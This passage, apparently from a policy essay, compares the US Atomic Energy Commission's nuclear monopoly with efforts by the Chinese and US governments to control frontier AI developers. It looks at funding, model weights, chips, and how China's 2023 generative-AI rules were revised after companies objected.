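| Shutdown | The AEC | Officials can suspend a service but can't recall published weights |

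The contractors had almost no formal authority, but they could leave when their contracts ended and keep what their engineers had learned. Chinese developers have much more formal authority but less chance of leaving, as the experience of Manus's founders shows.

### Why AI is harder to monopolize

The US government already owned the atomic industry in 1946 because it had paid for it. But companies and their investors have paid for most frontier AI, in both China and the United States. Alibaba alone promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing and AI over three years. If the Chinese government took over the country's AI industry, it would therefore face the same funding problem as the US government would in a takeover of its own.

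AI companies also bargain from a different position than utilities did in the 1950s. Utilities could hold out for better terms because nuclear power wasn't profitable and they didn't need it, but the government could have replaced reluctant utilities with a public power programme, as some Democrats wanted. AI developers have large and growing sales, and they can hold out because governments want their product. A government can't as easily replace the company with the strongest model, as the Pentagon found with Mythos.

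The Atomic Energy Commission could guard its monopoly because it could weigh uranium and plutonium. If someone stole a kilogram, its inventory would be a kilogram short. Stealing a copy of a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a government can own a model and still not know how many other people have it.

Chips are the nearest thing AI has to fissile material because few companies can make the best ones, frontier training needs them in large numbers, and officials can count them. Triolo reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objects to the comparison because the same chips run video games, logistics and medical imaging. Huang profits from chip exports, but he is right about the other uses. Unlike plutonium, a chip can also serve a customer on another continent over the internet, so officials who know where it is may still not know who is using it.

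An AI monopoly would therefore have to control data centres and people more than material. China is already trying to do some of both.

### Refusals and revisions

A company keeps real influence if it can refuse a government demand, or get the demand changed, and stay in business. The nuclear companies did this in 1957. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia chips is a weaker example, because officials wanted a good model as much as the company did, and DeepSeek wasn't getting one with Huawei chips. It would be stronger evidence if a Chinese developer refused to do something it was able to do, such as building a version of its model for the army or closing its weights.

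Such a refusal would probably happen in private, and the company would have every reason to keep it secret. Draft regulations are easier to study because China publishes many of them for comment before finalizing them. In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring AI-generated content to be "true and accurate", which no developer could have guaranteed. Companies and Chinese scholars objected. The final rules, issued three months later, required developers only to take effective measures to improve accuracy. They also dropped a proposed requirement to retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content, and added the exemption for services not offered to the public.

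Those changes are good evidence that developers could still influence the details of regulation in 2023. But the rules on political content stayed, and nobody seems to have publicly asked for their removal. Researchers could make the same comparison for each new Chinese rule, and for the US model-testing framework if the White House ever publishes the drafts that the companies reviewed in August.
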